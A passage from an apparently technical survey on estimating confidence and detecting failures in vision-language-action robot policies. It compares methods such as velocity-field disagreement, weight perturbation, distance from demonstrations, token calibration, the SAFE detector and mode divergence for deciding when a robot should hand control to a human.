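The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask questions. Each relevant question added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end, the model received a further reward equal to the share of missing facts it had found. With four missing facts, finding one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new fact. The reward therefore sets its own threshold for asking, but the model has to learn to estimate each question's chance.

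After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, found more of the missing facts and completed more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This suggests it learned something general about asking questions, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

An engineer can use recorded scores to set a threshold for requesting help, and HULA's agents needed no expert during training. Training an agent to decide when to ask, however, requires an expert or a convincing simulation of one, records of what happened with and without help, and a reward that penalizes each request. Jiang and colleagues built their simulated operators from real people's behaviour, and the simulated person in HIL-BENCH needed a prepared answer for each of 1,131 missing facts. If the operator later becomes busier, an engineer can raise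 a threshold the same day, while a learned rule may need a new reward and another round of training.

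## Estimating confidence in large pretrained and generative robot policies

Many robot arms now run vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of people steering robots. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, puts the success rates of such models at up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones.

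### From random noise to a movement

Some VLAs produce a movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces words. OpenVLA uses seven: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Each token has its own softmax distribution, so entropy and top probability can still be computed.

Other policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement. In a diffusion policy, the network repeatedly predicts the noise in the current numbers and the program removes some of it. In a flow policy, the network v gives a velocity, which the program follows in small steps δ from s = 0 to s = 1:

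x_{s+δ} = x_s + δ · v(x_s, s, observation)

Suppose every demonstrator steered 20° to the right at some point. If the random starting value is 1, a well-trained network gives a velocity of 19, and ten steps of 0.1 at that velocity bring the value to 20. If half the demonstrators steered 20° left instead, starting values below zero end at 20° left and those above zero at 20° right. Most of these policies output a chunk of movements for the next several time steps at once.

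### Why the earlier methods fit badly

A flow or diffusion policy gives no action probabilities, so a single pass doesn't provide an entropy. Sampling many actions gives a spread, but in the steering example the variance is 400 even though the policy has learned exactly what the demonstrators did. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) therefore treats the spread of sampled actions as mainly aleatoric. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same spread as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty. Lee and Har's reading is better because the weights stay fixed and only the noise changes.

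The spread of a policy's samples can still follow training coverage by accident. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that one policy's samples varied more on tasks it had never seen. The rank correlation between this spread and a lack of demonstrations was 0.64 at first, but fell to 0.21 once every task had some demonstrations.

Lee and Har point out that many pretrained VLAs were never trained with dropout, so switching units off may simply damage the model. Repeated passes also take time. In *SAFE*, drawing ten actions instead of one took 1.5 times as long for the flow model π0 and 2.2 times as long for π0-FAST, which outputs tokens. The paper describes this as too slow for real robots, but it would probably be acceptable for a slow-moving arm.

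Ensembles need more training as well as more forward passes. For SmolVLA, a small VLA with 550 million parameters, preparing a second network took about four hours on one GPU, plus 35 minutes each time the developers added demonstrations.

### Disagreement between two flow policies

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reduce the training needed for an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice, on the same data in different orders. Both networks receive the same observation and starting noise. The program follows each network's path from noise to movement, compares the two networks' velocities at each step, and averages the results across both paths.

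This velocity-field disagreement (VFD) approximates the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions:

KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] · E‖v₁(x_s) − v₂(x_s)‖² ds

Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart give 2 nats, which matches the usual formula. The factor s/(1 − s) makes a disagreement at s = 0.9 count 81 times as much as one at s = 0.1.

If both networks have learned to steer left half the time and right the other half, their velocities match and VFD is zero. A simpler score, the distance between one action sampled from each network, would still be 40° in half of all trials. On the ten long tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household jobs, the rank correlation between SmolVLA's uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.71 with VFD, 0.50 with the simpler score, and 0.31 with action-chunk entropy (ACE), which sorts sampled movements into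 bins and computes their entropy.

Römer and colleagues also used VFD to raise alarms during a run. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that triggered no alarm. VFD averaged 0.72 over two simulated benchmarks and a real arm, compared with 0.64 for the next-best method. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. They set the alarm thresholds using 10 or 20 successful runs per task and no failed runs.

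The real arm placed a bowl on a plate, stacked bowls and put a brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The researchers tried several cheaper versions there:

| Comparison | Balanced accuracy | Added time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two networks | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two networks, one noise sample at one step | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One network and a randomly altered copy, one noise sample at one step | 0.68 | 29 ms |

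The last two rows differ only in how the second network was made. Training it gave just two points more accuracy than copying the first network and adding random noise to its weights, so most of VFD's accuracy may be available without training an ensemble.

A single flow network also offers other uncertainty signals. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses the divergence of the velocity field, which shows whether nearby paths are converging. This captures ambiguity around the movement in progress, while the spread of samples covers all the movements the policy might make. *LM-X* (2026) trains the network to predict a variance along with each velocity, but warns that this variance does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

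### Small changes to the weights

Lee and Har built a full method around altered copies of one model. For each chosen weight matrix W₀, copy k uses

W_k = W₀ + (σ/√d) · A_k B_kᵀ

where A_k and B_k are tall, narrow matrices of random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the layer and σ sets the strength of the change. With 64 columns each, the two narrow matrices for a 2,048 × 2,048 layer hold 262,144 random numbers, a sixteenth of what a full matrix would need.

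The method runs the original model and four altered copies on the same observation with the same starting noise. The score is the variance of their movements, averaged over the chunk and then over the last five decisions. The robot always carries out the original model's movement. Each copy keeps its changes for the whole run, so new random numbers do not make the score jump.

The simulated test had 6,000 runs of the flow model π0.5, in 12 sets in which the researchers moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. The real-world test had 50 runs, in which the researchers gave a black cup to an arm trained to put a green cup in a box.

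| Score | AUROC, simulation | AUROC, real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Altered weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| ACE | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance of sampled movements | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |

Random network distillation trains one network to match the outputs of a second, fixed random network on features from familiar runs. The trained network's error tends to be larger on unfamiliar features. Lee and Har suggest that this method performed best on the real arm because, with a single task, anything unfamiliar was more likely to cause a failure.

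Scores from altered weights outperformed the variance of sampled movements in all 12 simulated sets, which supports the idea that changing the model is more informative than changing the noise. But ACE, which uses only sampled movements, had a higher AUROC than altered weights in six of the 12, so how a score summarises the samples can matter as much as where they come from. The study did not include dropout or a trained ensemble.

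The method needs no further training, but choosing σ requires some failed runs. Lee and Har chose it by comparing AUROC on earlier runs, including 10 failed ones on the real arm. The best σ was 0.6 for π0.5 in simulation, 0.1 for the same model on the real arm and 0.05 for another VLA. On the real arm, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than chance.

### Distance from the demonstrations

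*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* avoids a second model altogether. The program stores the policy's internal features z₁, …, z_N for observations from its training demonstrations, and measures how well they cover the features z of a new observation:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²) measures similarity, Z is the stored set, K is the matrix of similarities between members of Z, and λ is a small constant. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process. With one stored demonstration and λ = 0.001, it is 0.001 at the demonstration itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and almost 1 at 3ℓ. The method requires no examples of failure and does not change the policy.

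The researchers tested it on SmolVLA, in simulation only. The policy was trained on demonstrations of three of LIBERO's ten long tasks, and a stronger policy trained on all ten acted as the expert. They ranked 500 starting situations by uncertainty, handed the most uncertain ones to the expert, and compared the gain in success with the gain from random handovers. On their scale, random handovers score 0 and the best possible choice in hindsight scores 1.

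Averaged over policies from before and after ten rounds of added demonstrations, two versions of the score reached 0.50 and 0.51, and VFD, which uses two networks, reached 0.48. The faster version scored all 500 situations in 0.8 minutes, while VFD took 38.8 minutes. But ranking the tasks by their number of demonstrations gave 0.52. A robot facing a new task has no such count, so the score is still useful, but this test mostly shows that the score reflects which tasks the training covered.

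Choosing between situations within one task was much harder. After the ten rounds, the better version scored 0.11 and VFD 0.07. Chance explains part of this, since 44% of the variation in outcomes was between runs that started identically.

The researchers then trained new policies on all ten tasks and altered the inputs. The expert had trained with the same alterations. The better version now scored 0.46 within tasks, and VFD scored 0.40. Handing control to the expert helped most when the robot's wrist camera went black, where the expert succeeded half the time and the policy never did. But when something hid most of the target object, the expert's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the policy's.

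Separate scores for each input can also show which input is unfamiliar, so the robot could ask someone to check a camera or reword the instruction. But these scores miss unfamiliar combinations of inputs. When the instruction named objects from another task that were not in the scene, each input looked normal on its own, and the separate scores had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. A score computed after the network had combined its inputs detected the mismatch almost every time.

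### Calibrating token probabilities

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested whether a VLA's token probabilities match its chance of completing the task. They ran four token-based models on LIBERO, with 500 runs per set of tasks, and measured confidence by averaging the highest probability for each token in the first movement. If six tokens have a probability of 0.95 and the gripper token has 0.40, the confidence is 0.87, so the average can be high even when the model is very unsure about one part of the movement.

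The first correction averaged the VLA's confidence over different wordings of the instruction. A language model wrote 20 versions with the same meaning, and the VLA computed a confidence for each, but the robot still acted on the original wording. This required no record of past successes or failures, and it cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The gains were smaller for the other models, and two of the four error measures rose slightly for one of them.

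Their other correction gives each part of the movement its own adjustment:

confidence = (1/D) Σ_d sigmoid(α_d p_d + β_d)

where p_d is the top probability for part d and D is the number of parts. The program fits α_d and β_d to recorded runs, so it needs labelled outcomes. In the tests it used a fifth of the 500 runs. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between parts, and fitting them separately cut the error by almost 20% in some cases compared with one adjustment for all.

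Confidence was most informative about halfway through a run. At the start the policy had few observations, and near the end it could be confident about its next movement even after an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over a wine bottle. All the tests used simulated tasks that the models had trained on.

*SAFE* reports weaker results for the same kind of score. For OpenVLA on tasks left out of the detectors' training, four token-based scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. The two results are compatible, since a well-calibrated score need not separate successful runs from failed ones. *SAFE* also used the highest uncertainty in each run, while Zollo and Zemel mostly used the confidence before the first movement. Tang and colleagues instead applied a sliding-window maximum to token entropy.

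### Training a detector on internal features

The SAFE detector learns from examples to recognize failure using the features in the VLA's last layer, before the model turns them into a movement. One version uses a small network to convert the features at each decision into a number between 0 and 1, then adds these numbers up over the run. Another uses a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. Training raises the score on failed runs and lowers it on successful ones. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision.

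In plots of π0-FAST's features, failed runs from different tasks ended up in the same region, and one run entered it just after the robot dropped a pot. These plots led to the idea that if failures look alike across tasks, a failure detector trained on some tasks should work on others.

*SAFE* tested this with four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, keeping some tasks out of the detector's training. On those tasks, the detector's two versions averaged AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77. The best alternative, which compared features with their nearest neighbours among stored successes and failures, averaged 0.74, and the variance of ten sampled movements averaged 0.71. But for π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO, scores based on sampled movements did slightly better than SAFE. The comparison did not include dropout or an ensemble of policies.

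The recurrent version, which does not add up numbers over the run, did nearly as well as the summing version, so the length of failed runs probably does not explain most of the result.

On a real arm, the researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and left three tasks out of training. The summing version had the highest AUROC. Collecting 390 failures takes a lot of work and may be unacceptable for a robot that carries glass or works near people. The researchers set the alarm threshold using successful runs on the training tasks, so the guaranteed limit on false alarms does not extend to new tasks.

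### Divergence between modes in diffusion policies

He, Cao and Ciocarlie, in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, use the noise predictions that a diffusion policy already makes. Their method applies to policies that output a target position for the robot's hand:

1. Sample many positions close to the hand's current one.
2. Feed each to the network as if it were a nearly finished action. The predicted noise gives an arrow related to where the policy wants the hand to go.
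3. Fit mixtures of normal distributions to the arrows, with different numbers of groups, or modes, and keep the best fit.
4. Add the divergence between the modes to the variance within them.

The score is

U = D + α · V

where D averages 1 minus the cosine of the angle between each pair of mean arrows, V is the average variance within the modes and α is a constant. Two modes that point in opposite directions give D = 2, two at right angles give 1 and two in the same direction give 0. The paper chooses the number of modes by maximum likelihood, which on its own tends to favour more modes, so an engineer would need a penalty or separate test data to avoid splitting one group in two.

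This score rises when the policy must choose between directions that both networks have learned, whereas VFD does not. This was useful in one test, where the training data showed people opening three different drawers and the robot had no information about which one the operator wanted. The robot asked for help before choosing, then finished alone once the operator had moved its hand towards the right drawer. If any drawer had been acceptable, the request would have been unnecessary.

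The operator takes over when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of a separate set of recordings, and keeps control until the score drops back below that threshold. The method needs no failures and no operator during training. He and colleagues counted how many steps of human help each method needed to succeed every time in simulation.

| Method | Lifting new objects | Stacking cups | Opening a drawer |
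|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between modes | 16.9 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Diff-DAgger | 30.2 | 32.0 | 16.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 33.5 | 21.2 | 17.2 |
| HULA, adapted to recorded data | 55.7 | 54.0 | 21.7 |

Diff-DAgger also uses a diffusion policy and decides when to ask for help based on the policy's training loss. ThriftyDAgger measures novelty with an ensemble, but its policy was also less capable when it acted alone, so the table does not show how much of its extra help was due to a worse novelty score rather than a weaker policy. The comparison did not include asking for help at random moments, a baseline that earlier studies found hard to beat.

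On a real arm, the method completed four tasks with operator help on about 8.3% of steps, but He and colleagues did not test the competing methods on that arm. They also retrained the policy on the operator's corrections. In a real lifting task with new objects, this raised the success rate without help from 16% to 63%, compared with 31% after training on a larger set of complete demonstrations.

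### Whether the studies agree on a best signal

The methods differ in the data they need and in how far the researchers have tested them:

| Method | Needs examples of failure? | Real robot? | What was new in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | no | three tasks | backgrounds, layouts, camera views |
| Altered weights | to set the strength | one task | positions, surroundings, objects |
| Distance from demonstrations | no | no | tasks, altered inputs |
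| Rewording the instruction | no | no | nothing |
| Adjusting token probabilities | yes | no | nothing |
| SAFE | yes | 13 tasks | tasks |
| Divergence between modes | no | four tasks | objects, hidden views, unstated goals |

None of these comparisons included dropout sampling, so they do not show whether it would work in a VLA trained with dropout. Ensembles did well in both studies that tested VFD, but a single model's distance from its demonstrations did about as well with far less computation.

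Results for the other scores vary between studies. ACE came second in Lee and Har's simulation, but on Römer and colleagues' real arm it was at least 14 points less accurate than even the version of VFD that needs the least computation. Random network distillation was the best score for the black cup but one of the weaker ones on SAFE's new tasks. Detecting novelty seems to work when a robot has one job and most changes disrupt it, but to work badly when the robot can cope with many changes.

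Methods with the same name may also differ. SAFE trained one distillation detector on successes and another on failures and subtracted one score from the other, while Lee and Har used successes alone. STAC, which measures how much overlapping chunks change from one decision to the next, originally used 256 samples, and SAFE's version used ten. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) had to redefine STAC for OpenVLA, which outputs one movement at a time and so has no overlapping chunks. ACE still works for OpenVLA, but it covers a single movement instead of a whole chunk. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, found that token-based and continuous models fail in different ways at the level of motor commands, and concluded that no single monitor suits both.

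The studies also differ in what they count as failures. Lee and Har counted a run on their real arm as a failure if it had not finished within 35 decisions or if someone stopped it for safety. Valle and colleagues had experts grade the quality of 908 simulated runs that had all succeeded, and several uncertainty scores had a moderate to strong correlation with the grades. A robot that drops a cup twice and then places it correctly counts as a success in most of the other studies, but as low quality in theirs. How often the policy fails also matters, and the success rate in Lee and Har's 12 sets ranged from 11% to 98%.

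Most of these tests measured whether a score predicts failure, but not whether a handover would have helped. The study by He and colleagues did hand control to people, but it didn't compare the results with those from random requests. The study of distance from demonstrations made that comparison, but it handed control to a second policy instead of a person.
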